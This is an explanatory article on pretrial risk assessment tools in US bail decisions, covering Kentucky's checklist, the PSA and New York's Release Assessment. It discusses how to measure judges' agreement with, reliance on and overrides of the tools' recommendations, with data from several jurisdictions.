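# How far judges follow pretrial risk assessment recommendations, and whether their departures are right

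## How a risk score reaches a bail judge

A pretrial risk assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Many American courts use one when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) found that close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used such a tool. The assessment produces a risk score, which may be a number or a category. In many places, local policy adds a recommendation, such as release without money bail, but the judge does not have to follow it.

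Researchers often call missed court dates and new arrests pretrial misconduct, though the exact definition varies by study. They also measure different things when they ask whether judges "follow" the advice. The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, and a judge who never looked at the recommendation can still match it. Reliance is how much the score or recommendation changes the decision, so measuring it requires an estimate of what the judge would have decided without it. Whether a judge who saw the advice was right to override it depends on how the defendant would have behaved after release. Agreement, reliance and the quality of overrides all depend on what information reaches the judge and when.

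### The first appearance

Soon after booking, a judicial officer sets the terms on which a defendant can leave jail. Courts call this proceeding a first appearance, an arraignment or a bail hearing. The officer may be a judge, a magistrate or, in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner.

The mildest outcome is release on recognizance (ROR), where the defendant promises to return to court and doesn't have to pay or report to anyone. Supervised release adds conditions such as regular check-ins. Money bail requires the defendant to put up a sum before leaving jail, and some courts can also order detention outright. In practice, money bail often results in detention too. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his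 trial.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains Dane County's own terms for bail decisions. A signature bond sets a sum of money but requires no payment in advance. The county rarely tries to collect the sum afterwards, so a signature bond works much like release on recognizance (ROR). A cash bond must be paid before the person is released. Wisconsin law has a procedure for holding someone without bond, but local officials consider it too burdensome to use. A commissioner who doesn't want release to be nearly automatic therefore sets a cash bond, knowing that a high one may keep the person in jail until the case ends.

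In Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates the risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the call and before any prosecutor has reviewed the charge. For *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) listened to eight sample calls that the state had put online. The officers gave the judge the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident that quoted the police report.

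Dane County holds its bail hearings in person, normally within 48 hours of arrest, and each lasts three to seven minutes. The commissioner has the charges and a sworn police affidavit on screen. A prosecutor speaks, usually about the charges and the criminal record. A public defender answers, often with a one-page sheet from a jail interview that covers the defendant's home, family and job. Greiner and colleagues observed that the commissioner ordinarily orders a signature bond when the prosecutor agrees to one. A decision can therefore match the risk assessment's recommendation just because the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond.

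States also differ on what the judge may consider. New York judges may set bail only to secure the defendant's return to court, not because of a perceived danger to the public. In Wisconsin the amount of bail must also be set to secure the defendant's appearance, but a commissioner can add other conditions to protect people from serious harm. So a score that combines missed court dates with new arrests, as Kentucky's did, would suit the law in some states better than in others.

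### From a record to a recommendation

A pretrial risk assessment assigns points for facts about the defendant. The total determines the defendant's risk category, and local policy sets the recommended action for each category. The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment is a checklist simple enough to score by hand. The state's pretrial agency built it by fitting a regression, a statistical model of which facts are associated with later misconduct, to its own court data. The version below was in use from March 2011 to July 2013.

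A hypothetical defendant is arrested for shoplifting, a misdemeanor. He moved to the county four months ago and works full time. He has another open case, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date in a misdemeanor case. The questions and points used to score him come from Albright.

| Question | Points if yes | Points if no | His answer | His points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
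| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 | No | 2 |
| Verified, sufficient means of support? | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 | Yes | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case? | 2 | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case? | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
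| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **13** |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The defendant has 13 points, so he is a moderate risk. If he lost his job and had no other support, he would have 14 and become a high risk. If his other case had closed before this arrest, he would have 6 and still be a moderate risk. The pretrial officer told the judge the level but not the points, so the judge could not use the score to distinguish a defendant with 13 points from one with 6, although other facts on the call might distinguish them.

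The points are estimates, and Kentucky had just revised them. *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation* (Austin, Ocker and Bhati, 2010) tested the older 13-question form, and the state changed seven of the point values in March 2011. For example, an open case went from 5 points to 7, and an earlier missed court date went from 4 to 2.

The checklist does not determine which action to recommend at each score. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The invented shoplifter gets the lenient recommendation at 13 points and no recommendation at 14. The data did not require that cutoff. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, yet before the law judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges'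 existing practice would have covered scores below 4 rather than below 14. The legislature could have chosen that cutoff, or one in between, without changing the checklist's weights.

The risk score is a statistical estimate that can be more or less accurate. The recommendation also includes a judgment about how much misconduct a community should accept to keep people out of jail before trial, which data on past defendants cannot settle. A judge can therefore fully accept the estimate and still depart from the recommendation.

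### The Public Safety Assessment and New York's Release Assessment

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with funding from the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. By 2020 dozens of jurisdictions had adopted the PSA, including three states that used it statewide. Its nine factors include age and the current charge, but Arnold Ventures (2013) described them as based largely on prior criminal history. Staff can find all nine in official records without interviewing the defendant.

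The PSA gives a defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Higher scores mean higher risk. A separate yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the recommendation comes from a decision-making framework (DMF) that is not part of the PSA. The DMF is a table in which each jurisdiction matches the scores to a release decision and, if it wishes, a level of supervision. Judges in two counties can therefore get different recommendations for defendants with the same scores.

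In Dane County, staff prepared 15 to 30 of these assessments on an average court day and printed the report for the parties, except in cases where a randomized trial withheld it. Judges who reviewed bail later could also consult the printouts, but few did. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, told Greiner and colleagues that he concentrated on the two scores and the events behind them. He gave little weight to the DMF recommendation, and little to the violence flag because he did not know how it was calculated. One judge's habits don't establish how others use the report, but they show that a judge described as "using the PSA" may rely on only part of it.

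New York City's Release Assessment predicts only court attendance. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, interview people in the courthouse cells before arraignment and add details from the official criminal record. The score runs from 0 to 25, and a higher score means the defendant is more likely to attend court. The judge, the prosecution and the defence receive the score and one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, consider all options, or no release on recognizance.

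A score of 19 or more always brings a recommendation of release on recognizance (ROR). Between 12 and 18, defendants with the same score can receive different recommendations depending on the charge, and the strictest are for violent felonies. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, explain this as an assumption that judges will want more certainty before they release someone accused of violence. That may be a realistic view of judges, but the stricter advice does not reflect a lower chance of returning to court. People whom New York courts release on violent felony charges are more likely than others to return, even after controlling for other factors.

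Other places also build the charge into their local tables. The study *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* cautions that a table that weights the charge more heavily than the risk score may limit the tool's ability to manage risk. When a judge departs from such a table's recommendation, the disagreement may have little to do with the score.

### How well the scores predict

Most studies of these tools summarise accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who went on to miss court had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen released person who attended every date. A tie counts as half.

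Suppose a court releases six people. Two miss court, with scores of 13 and 6, and four attend, with scores of 2, 4, 8 and 11. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who attended gives eight pairs. The person with 13 outscores all four who attended, and the person with 6 outscores two of them, so the tool ranks six of the eight pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75.

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than flipping a coin, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. At 0.65, the tool puts about 65 of every 100 pairs in the right order, and at 0.8 it puts about 80 in the right order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that researchers like the measure because it does not depend on where anyone draws the line between low and high risk, which is a normative choice.

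*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), the main systematic review of pretrial tools, covered 11 studies of six tools, including the PSA, from the literature up to December 2018. The AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The review describes predictive validity as typically "good to excellent", which is generous, because even at the top of that range a tool wrongly ranks more than a quarter of pairs in which one defendant had the predicted outcome and the other did not. New York's tool did better in a recent test on arraignments from 2022 and 2023, with an AUC of 0.796.

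A judge can read the likelihood of misconduct from a risk score only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of people with an estimated 10% risk fail. A tool can rank defendants well without being calibrated, and few validation studies report calibration. The category names make the likelihood even harder to judge, because "high risk" means only higher than other defendants. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment 101* notes that failure rates are typically low even in Kentucky's high-risk group. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that no more than about 3% of released people are arrested for a violent crime during pretrial release. New York's attendance rates by score give a better sense of scale, since 96% of people with the top score of 25 attended every court date, compared with under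 50% of those with 11 or less.

The tool misranks enough defendants that a judge could do better in particular cases. Judges sometimes have information that the tool does not use, from the police affidavit or from what a defence lawyer says about a new job. They also react to things that predict little, such as a defendant's demeanour, and they get tired. It is hard to tell from accuracy figures like these whether judges' departures improve on the score, because the figures cover only people whom judges released, and nobody observed how those who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

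## How often decisions match the recommendation

The usual way to describe judges' use of a risk assessment is to count the decisions that match its recommendation. From 2021 to 2023, New York City's assessment recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for most people charged with violent felonies, and judges granted ROR to 30% of those it recommended. Nobody knows how often the judges read the recommendation, so the 30% figure doesn't show that they mostly rejected it. They also granted ROR so rarely in these cases that the figure would have been only slightly higher if everyone who received ROR had been recommended for it.

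### Agreement, departure, override and reliance

The agreement rate covers only cases in which the decision could have matched the recommendation. In those cases, any decision that doesn't match is a departure. A departure is an override only if the judge had received the recommendation. An override is harsher if it restricts the defendant more than recommended, and more lenient if less.

Researchers use these terms differently. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) calls agreement "concurrence", harsher departures "overrides" and more lenient ones "underrides". Here "override" covers both harsher and more lenient departures.

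The difference between a departure and an override matters most where some judges never get the recommendation. The A2J Lab, a research group, ran a randomized trial in Dane County that withheld the assessment from commissioners in a random half of hearings. In those hearings, a decision that differed from the recommendation was a departure but not an override, because the commissioner had not seen the recommendation.

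The agreement rate doesn't measure reliance, meaning how much the tool changes judges' decisions, because nobody observes what the same judge would have decided in the same case without it. The rate can be high or low at any level of reliance.

Two hypothetical judges each see 100 defendants, and the tool recommends ROR for 80 of them and against it for 20. The first judge never opens the report. She grants ROR to everyone with no record of missing court, who happen to be the same 80 people. Her agreement rate is 100%, but her reliance on the tool is zero. The second judge reads every report. Without it, he would have granted ROR to only 10 of the 80 and to none of the other 20. After reading it, he grants ROR to those 10 and to 20 more of the 80. His decisions match the recommendation in 50 of the 100 cases (30 releases and 20 refusals), and the tool changed 20 of his decisions.

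A judge can also rely on the score while departing from the recommendation. The Dane County judge who focused on the two PSA scores and gave little weight to the framework's recommendation might do that often. Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey in 30 jurisdictions that used the PSA, where 80% of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their release decisions. In the county they studied, only 53% of decisions matched the recommendation. The two figures would be compatible even if the survey had covered the same judges.

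### What New York City's judges decided

Goh and colleagues analysed 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 in which a judge had to make a release decision. The Release Assessment recommended ROR for 88% of the defendants, recommended against it for 9%, and gave the middle recommendation, "consider all options", for about 4%. Judges granted ROR in 63% of all cases.

When the assessment recommended ROR, only ROR counted as a match. When it recommended against ROR, a judge could match it with supervised release, bail or remand (detention without bail). The researchers left "consider all options" unscored because no decision could contradict it.

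Judges followed recommendations for release on recognizance (ROR) in 30% of violent felony cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 83% of misdemeanor cases. They followed recommendations against ROR in 96% of violent felony cases, 89% of nonviolent felony cases and 75% of misdemeanor cases. Of the people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for ROR, judges put 29% on supervised release and set bail for or remanded another 41%. Goh and colleagues focus on violent felonies because New York's bail reform law left nearly all of them eligible for bail.

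They warn that they cannot tell whether judges considered the recommendations at all. A judge might match a recommendation by weighing similar facts, or depart from it without having read it. Under the definition above, every departure in New York still counts as an override, because the assessment goes to the judge before each arraignment.

The behavioural design group ideas42 (2021) interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defence lawyers across the five boroughs about the city's previous assessment. The interviews suggest that judges sometimes ignored the assessment and sometimes reviewed it but disregarded its recommendation. Better presentation might help with the first problem, but a judge who has read the recommendation and disagrees with it would need a reason to change her mind. The Goh data can't show how many departures were of each kind.

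### What a judge who ignored the tool would score

Goh and colleagues call agreement below 50% low and above 80% high, though they acknowledge that no official standard exists. A better benchmark is the rate of agreement a judge would reach by chance.

New York judges granted ROR in 25% of all violent felony cases. A judge who ignored the tool and granted ROR in a random 25% of cases would grant it to a quarter of the people recommended for it and a quarter of those recommended against it. She would therefore match 25% of the recommendations for ROR and 75% of those against. If she granted ROR at random in a share *r* of cases, the match rates would be *r* and 1 − *r*.

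The assessment recommended ROR in 79 of every 100 violent felony cases, and judges granted it in 25. Judges therefore followed at most 25 of every 79 ROR recommendations, or 32%, which assumes that everyone granted ROR had been recommended for it. The table shows the same maximum for each type of charge, calculated from the rates that Goh and colleagues report.

| | Violent felonies | Nonviolent felonies | Misdemeanors |
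| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment recommended ROR | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judges granted ROR | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| **Recommendations for ROR** | | | |
| Followed | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Followed by a random judge | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| Highest possible rate | 32% | 55% | 85% |
| **Recommendations against ROR** | | | |
| Followed | 96% | 89% | 75% |
| Followed by a random judge | 75% | 58% | 22% |

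A fixed cutoff for "high" agreement can be misleading because it ignores how much agreement would occur by chance. The 83% agreement for misdemeanors is only five points above chance, while the 75% agreement with misdemeanor recommendations against ROR is 53 points above it.

In violent felony cases, judges followed 30% of ROR recommendations, and they could have followed at most 32% without granting ROR more often. More than nine in ten of the people granted ROR had been recommended for it. So New York's low agreement in felony cases comes mostly from how rarely judges grant ROR, rather than from granting it to people the assessment recommended against.

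Agreement above the chance rate still isn't evidence that judges rely on the recommendations. In violent felony cases, 30% of people with a recommendation for ROR got it, compared with 4% of people with a recommendation against. Judges could produce that gap by following the recommendations, or by reading the criminal record, which shows the past warrants, recent convictions and pending cases that the assessment counts. A judge who has never opened the assessment but distrusts people who have missed court will refuse ROR to many of the people it recommends against.

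The assessment recommends release on recognizance (ROR) at every score from 19 up, but judges granted it more often to people with higher scores. In violent felony cases they granted it to 39% of people with the top score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. In nonviolent felony cases the rate fell from 71% at the top score to 37% at 19 or 20. The recommendation can't explain these differences, but judges may have been responding to the score itself or to the warrants and convictions that lower it.

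Agreement can also change while the tool stays the same. The city introduced the current version of its assessment in late 2019. In violent felony cases, judges followed 44% of its ROR recommendations in early 2020, before the pandemic reached the courts, 33% in the last quarter of that year, and 30% by 2023. The pandemic disrupted the courts, and 2020 was also the first year of the state's bail reform. Judges may just have become more cautious about release without losing faith in the assessment, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish between the two.

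### Differences by borough, charge and race

In nonviolent felonies, Bronx judges' decisions matched 72% of recommendations for release on recognizance (ROR), the highest rate of any borough. The rate was 58% in Brooklyn and between 39% and 43% in the other three boroughs. Bronx judges were also the least likely to follow a recommendation against ROR. They did so in 67% of nonviolent felonies, compared with 91% to 97% elsewhere, and in half of misdemeanors. Judges who release more people will match more recommendations to release and fewer recommendations not to, whatever they think of the tool. The Bronx figures are better explained by a greater readiness to release than by unusual trust in the assessment.

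For violent felonies, the boroughs barely differed, with agreement between 27% and 33%. Goh and colleagues then adjusted for charge, criminal history, demographics and year. Across all charges, Bronx judges were 11 percentage points more likely to follow an ROR recommendation than Staten Island judges, and Brooklyn judges were nine points more likely. Manhattan's raw rates were among the lowest, partly because it had more defendants with past convictions, pending cases and warrants. After the adjustment, Staten Island had the lowest rate. Policies in each borough's prosecutor's office could explain part of the remaining differences, since older research found that prosecutors' requests heavily influence New York judges, but the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of those policies.

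The boroughs also moved in different directions. Between 2021 and 2023, agreement with ROR recommendations in violent felony cases fell from 38% to 27% in Queens and rose from 26% to 35% in Staten Island. The citywide rate fell by only one percentage point, so a stable citywide rate can hide large changes in particular courthouses.

The type of charge made a larger difference than the borough. Among violent felonies, judges followed 48% of ROR recommendations for assault and 11% for firearm and other weapons charges. Judges were 53 percentage points less likely to follow an ROR recommendation for a violent felony than for a misdemeanor, and 52 points less likely after the adjustments. So differences in the defendants' records explain almost none of the gap.

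Judges were also less likely to follow an ROR recommendation when the defendant had recent warrants, a recent conviction or a pending case. They were about half as likely to follow it for people with no current address as for people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give these facts too much weight, because the assessment had already counted them and still recommended ROR.

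The comparison doesn't quite prove that, because people with the same recommendation still differ in how likely they are to attend. Among those who score 25, 96% attend every court date, compared with 93% of those who score 23 or 24. Some of the judges' extra caution may reflect these differences. But a difference of three percentage points in attendance is small next to a ten-point drop in ROR for violent felonies, so overrating seems likely to be part of the explanation.

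In violent felony cases, judges followed recommendations for release on recognizance (ROR) less often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants, although the assessment recommended ROR at nearly the same rate for all three groups. It recommended ROR for 78% of Black, 78% of Hispanic and 77% of white defendants. Judges followed that recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 43% of the white defendants, and set bail for 44%, 39% and 29% respectively.

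In violent felony cases, the gap between Black and white defendants in receiving the recommended ROR shrank from 17 percentage points to nine after Goh and colleagues controlled for other factors, and the gap in bail shrank from 15 points to six. Across charges of every severity, the adjusted gap in ROR was three points. Goh and colleagues attribute the racial gaps to judges putting too much weight on criminal history and housing, but differences in the factors they measured account for only about half of the gap in violent felony cases.

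Part of that remainder may come from details missing from the data. The data recorded charges only in broad groups, one of which put robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping together, and the only measures of criminal history were those in the assessment. The researchers note that the gaps don't necessarily reflect overt racial bias, since judges may be acting on facts that correlate with race and that they wrongly believe predict missed court dates. Whatever the reason, Black defendants were less likely to get ROR than white defendants with the same recommendation.

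### What counts as a match, and which cases count

New York's 30% match rate for violent felonies counts supervised release as a departure. That is reasonable, since supervision restricts people who the assessment predicts would return to court without it. If any release without bail counted as a match, the rate would be 59%, because judges granted ROR to 30% of these defendants and supervised release to 29%.

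In Cook County, Illinois, it is hard to say what counts as following a recommendation of "Maximum Conditions." *Protecting Pretrial Freedom* (2019), an advocacy report, calls it the closest thing to a recommendation of detention and reports that 56% of the people who received it were jailed before trial. Those decisions match the recommendation if it means detention, but are harsher than recommended if it means release under the strictest supervision.

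Middle categories cause a similar problem. "Consider all options" covers only about 4% of New York cases, so leaving it out makes little difference. But suppose 40 of every 100 recommendations were open-ended like this, and judges followed 30 of the other 60. The agreement rate would be 50% if the researcher dropped the 40 open-ended cases and 70% if the researcher counted them all as matches.

The agreement rate also depends on which cases are counted. Goh and colleagues left out people who received a desk appearance ticket, which lets someone come to arraignment later instead of waiting in a courthouse cell. Staff don't interview these people, so judges have no recommendation to follow. In 2022 about 24% of those charged with misdemeanors or the lowest class of felony received a ticket. Judges would probably have released many of them, so assessing them might well have raised agreement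 with ROR recommendations. The study also excluded cases that ended at arraignment, defendants under 18, noncriminal charges, and people without a recommendation, including those who declined the interview.

New Jersey sorts its cases even earlier. In 2023, 63% of its 68,993 defendants received a summons and went free immediately, according to New Jersey Courts. The other 37% went to jail to await a risk assessment and a first appearance. An agreement rate based on first appearances would therefore leave out everyone officials had already released with a summons. The state courts' report for 2022 to 2024 has sections on new charges, court attendance and the accuracy of the PSA, but none on how often judges follow the recommendations.

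### Rates from other places

Bechtel and colleagues studied a large county in the southeastern United States that had recently adopted the PSA. Their data cover 8,486 people booked into the county's jail in 2017 and 2018. Judges' decisions to release or detain matched the pretrial officer's recommendation in 53% of cases.

| | Judge detained | Judge released | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer recommended detention | 2,984 | 3,635 | 6,619 |
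| Officer recommended release | 352 | 1,515 | 1,867 |
| Total | 3,336 | 5,150 | 8,486 |

Officers recommended detention for 78% of people, judges detained 39%, and the two agreed in 53% of cases. If judges had chosen that 39% at random, they would have agreed with officers in 44% of cases (78% of 39%, plus 22% of 61%). The highest agreement possible at that detention rate is 61%, so the actual rate is about halfway between chance and the maximum.

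Decisions matched the recommendation at fairly similar rates in this county (53%) and in New York (51% for ROR recommendations in nonviolent felonies), but judges departed from it in opposite directions. In this county, 3,635 of the 3,987 departures (91%) were more lenient than the recommendation. In New York's felony cases, judges who departed were mostly stricter than an assessment that favoured release.

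The 53% may also have little to do with the PSA. The county's framework included no recommendation to detain, so the officers added those recommendations themselves. They recommended detention for 53% of people with the lowest possible score for risk of a new arrest. A judge who released one of these people departed from the officer's recommendation but may have followed the PSA more closely than the officer did. The article's breakdown by charge severity is unusable because one table lists 5,505 felonies and another lists 5,505 misdemeanors.

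Bechtel and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Copp and colleagues of a southeastern judicial district that used Virginia's pretrial tool. Fewer than half of the decisions matched the tool's recommendation, and judges tended to be harsher than recommended.

Averages like these can hide large differences between judges. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges with high rates of following it released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates. As in the Bronx, much of that pattern could arise because some judges are more lenient in general, even if all of them use the tool in the same way.

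The most recent figures come from Cook County, Illinois. The state has abolished money bail, and judges now hold a detention hearing when a prosecutor petitions to keep someone in jail. The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), an advocacy group, trained more than 50 volunteers to watch 167 of these hearings over six weeks in spring 2025. WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reported that judges ordered detention in 73.8% of them. About 30.5% of the defendants had low PSA scores, which signal release with limited conditions. Judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80.4% of these low-scoring defendants, or roughly 41 of 51 people.

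The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice concludes in its full report that judges "do not appear to be" taking the scores into account. That may be right, but the 80.4% figure can't establish it without a comparison to how often judges jailed or monitored people with higher scores in the same hearings. The figure also covers only defendants whom prosecutors tried to detain, and two-thirds of the cases involved a gun possession charge, so it provides little evidence of how Cook County treats low-risk defendants in general. The chief judge's office objected to the overall detention figure for a different reason, telling WTTW News that the law sets no quota for detention or release.

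## What changed when Kentucky required judges to use risk scores

Pretrial officers in Kentucky had scored defendants' risk for years, but judges were free to ignore the scores. In June 2011, a new law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider them and recommended release without money bail for most defendants. Researchers could then estimate how much judges relied on the scores by comparing bail decisions before and after the change.

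### What judges had to do, before and after

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, and its own checklist dates from 2006. Before the new law, the pretrial officer could mention the defendant's risk level on the phone call with the judge, but didn't have to. The level didn't come with a recommended action.

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of significant growth in the number of people Kentucky incarcerated. According to Albright, it required the call between the officer and the judge to include the defendant's risk level. The law recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who wanted to set it anyway had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk," were enough.

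The statute's wording is stronger than "recommend." The 2011 text in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* says the court "shall order" release on recognizance or on an unsecured bond for defendants who pose a low risk of flight, are likely to appear and are unlikely to endanger others. An unsecured bond is a sum the person owes only if they miss court (Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, *Disparate Justice*).

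But the judge decides whether the defendant fits that description. Another part of the state's bail law, set out in Casemine's *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond*, lets a judge refuse simple release if she finds, in her discretion, that the person is a flight risk or a danger to others. A judge who disagreed with the checklist could therefore lawfully set money bail, so researchers treat the rule as a recommendation.

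The law's wording also changed after 2011. The original subsection on what a court must consider lists flight, failure to appear and danger, but not the risk assessment. The 2014 text, also on Justia, adds that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment," and the more recent text on FindLaw keeps that sentence. Albright nevertheless dates the duty to consider the risk level to June 2011.

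Kentucky kept its rule on releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants when it switched to the PSA in July 2013, but the new tool changed who fell into those groups. Adams Attorneys, a law firm, describes a total from 2 to 12, which is the range produced by adding two scores that each run from 1 to 6. Totals of 2 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 9 as moderate and 10 or more as high. From 2017, many people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors could be released automatically, before a judge saw the case, if their total was 7 or less.

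| | Before June 8, 2011 | June 2011 to June 2013 | From July 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Kentucky's checklist | Kentucky's checklist | PSA |
| Did the judge have to consider it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendation at low or moderate risk | None | Release without money bail | Release without money bail |
| Recommendation at high risk | None | None | None |
| How a judge could depart | Nothing to depart from | Give a reason, such as flight risk | Find a flight risk or a danger |

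### Release without money bail rose, then fell back

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compares bail decisions before and after the law in more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, according to The Intercept's (2020) account of the study. The rise was larger for people at low or moderate risk, as one would expect if the law caused it.

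More than half of the 13-point rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told the same outlet that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

Stevenson also found that the law affected the type of bail judges set much more than how many people got out of jail. One reason is that some people can pay money bail. The Advocate-Messenger's *Study says Kentucky's 50th Circuit Court has been discriminating against poor defendants* describes a defendant whose bond a judge reduced to $5,000, of which he had to pay 5%. He paid $250 and a $25 filing fee, and left jail the next day. A researcher would count that decision as money bail even though the defendant was released.

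Kentucky judges can also revise bail soon after setting it. If a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the terms to make release more likely. So some people released immediately under the new law would probably have left jail a day or two later under the old one. Getting out sooner still matters to someone who could lose a job over a missed shift, but it may barely change the share of defendants released before trial.

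Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also rose after the law, so the extra releases did some harm. But the rise doesn't show that judges released the wrong people, because when more people are free before trial, more of them can miss court or be arrested, even if the additional people are no riskier than those judges were already releasing. Evaluating the decisions would require comparing how many of the additional people missed court or were arrested with the harm of keeping them all in jail.

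Judges also differed in how much their decisions changed. Stevenson found different trends across Kentucky's regions, and once she accounted for them, the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention. A statewide average can therefore combine courts that changed a lot with courts that hardly changed. The Advocate-Messenger reports that the courts serving Boyle and Mercer counties offered non-monetary bonds at some of the lowest rates in the state, although the same statute and risk assessment applied there.

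### What else could have moved the trend

Stevenson's before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes around the same time. A slow trend, such as a gradual softening of attitudes towards drug offences, is unlikely to explain the sudden rise in June 2011. But House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and 110 sections, and parts other than the risk score requirement could also have affected bail decisions.

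The most worrying part of the bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so fewer people with minor charges reached the bail call. Judges had probably been releasing many of these people without money bail. Without them, a judge who kept to the same standards would have granted release without money bail to a smaller share of the people who remained. The 13-point rise would therefore underestimate the effect of requiring risk scores.

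Other influences could have pushed the figure up. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and judges might have responded to that even if the bill had never mentioned risk scores. Kentucky had also changed the points on its checklist in March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect, so some defendants were in a different risk category than they would have been the previous winter.

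The effect wore off over more than four years, so any gradual change in charges, defendants or judges could have contributed, and Kentucky switched to the PSA partway through. Stevenson's explanation, that judges returned to old habits, is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the law caused the initial jump.

The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the score (telling a judge the defendant's risk level) from the effect of the recommendation (attaching an action to a level the judge already knows). The law required judges who had been ignoring the risk level to hear it, and at the same time gave all judges a recommended action for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

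A court designing a system needs an accurate tool if judges respond mainly to the score, but where officials put the cutoff may matter more if judges respond mainly to the recommendation.

### Comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff

Albright uses the same law to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Defendants who scored above the cutoff, with 14 points or more, got no recommendation before or after June 2011, so their cases show how bail decisions might have changed without one.

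An invented example shows how the subtraction works. Suppose that judges in an imaginary county granted release without money bail at the following rates.

| Invented figures | Before the law | After the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the cutoff | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Just above the cutoff | 24% | 27% | 3 points |
| Gap between them | 6 points | 18 points | 12 points |

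Leniency rose by 15 points for defendants below the cutoff and by three points for those above it, where there was no recommendation. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of 12 points. This estimate is right only if, without the recommendation, leniency would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Comparing the two groups only after the law would give 18 points, but six of those points were there before the law.

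Albright's comparison used district judges' first bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when the revised points took effect, to June 30, 2013, just before Kentucky adopted the PSA, so the scoring stayed the same throughout. She left out offences for which the law directed police to issue citations, so that the change in policing couldn't alter the mix of cases. The state's data included each defendant's risk level but not their point total, so she calculated the total from the recorded answers.

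She first compared everyone at low or moderate risk with everyone at high risk. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. The recommendation raised that rate by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. (The paper's text gives 15 points and about 131,000 cases, while its table of results gives 16 points and 142,466 cases.) The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13, by about 10 to 20 points.

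The recommendation changed about 15 of every 100 decisions, raising the agreement rate from 31% to 46%, but judges still overrode it in more than half of the cases it covered.

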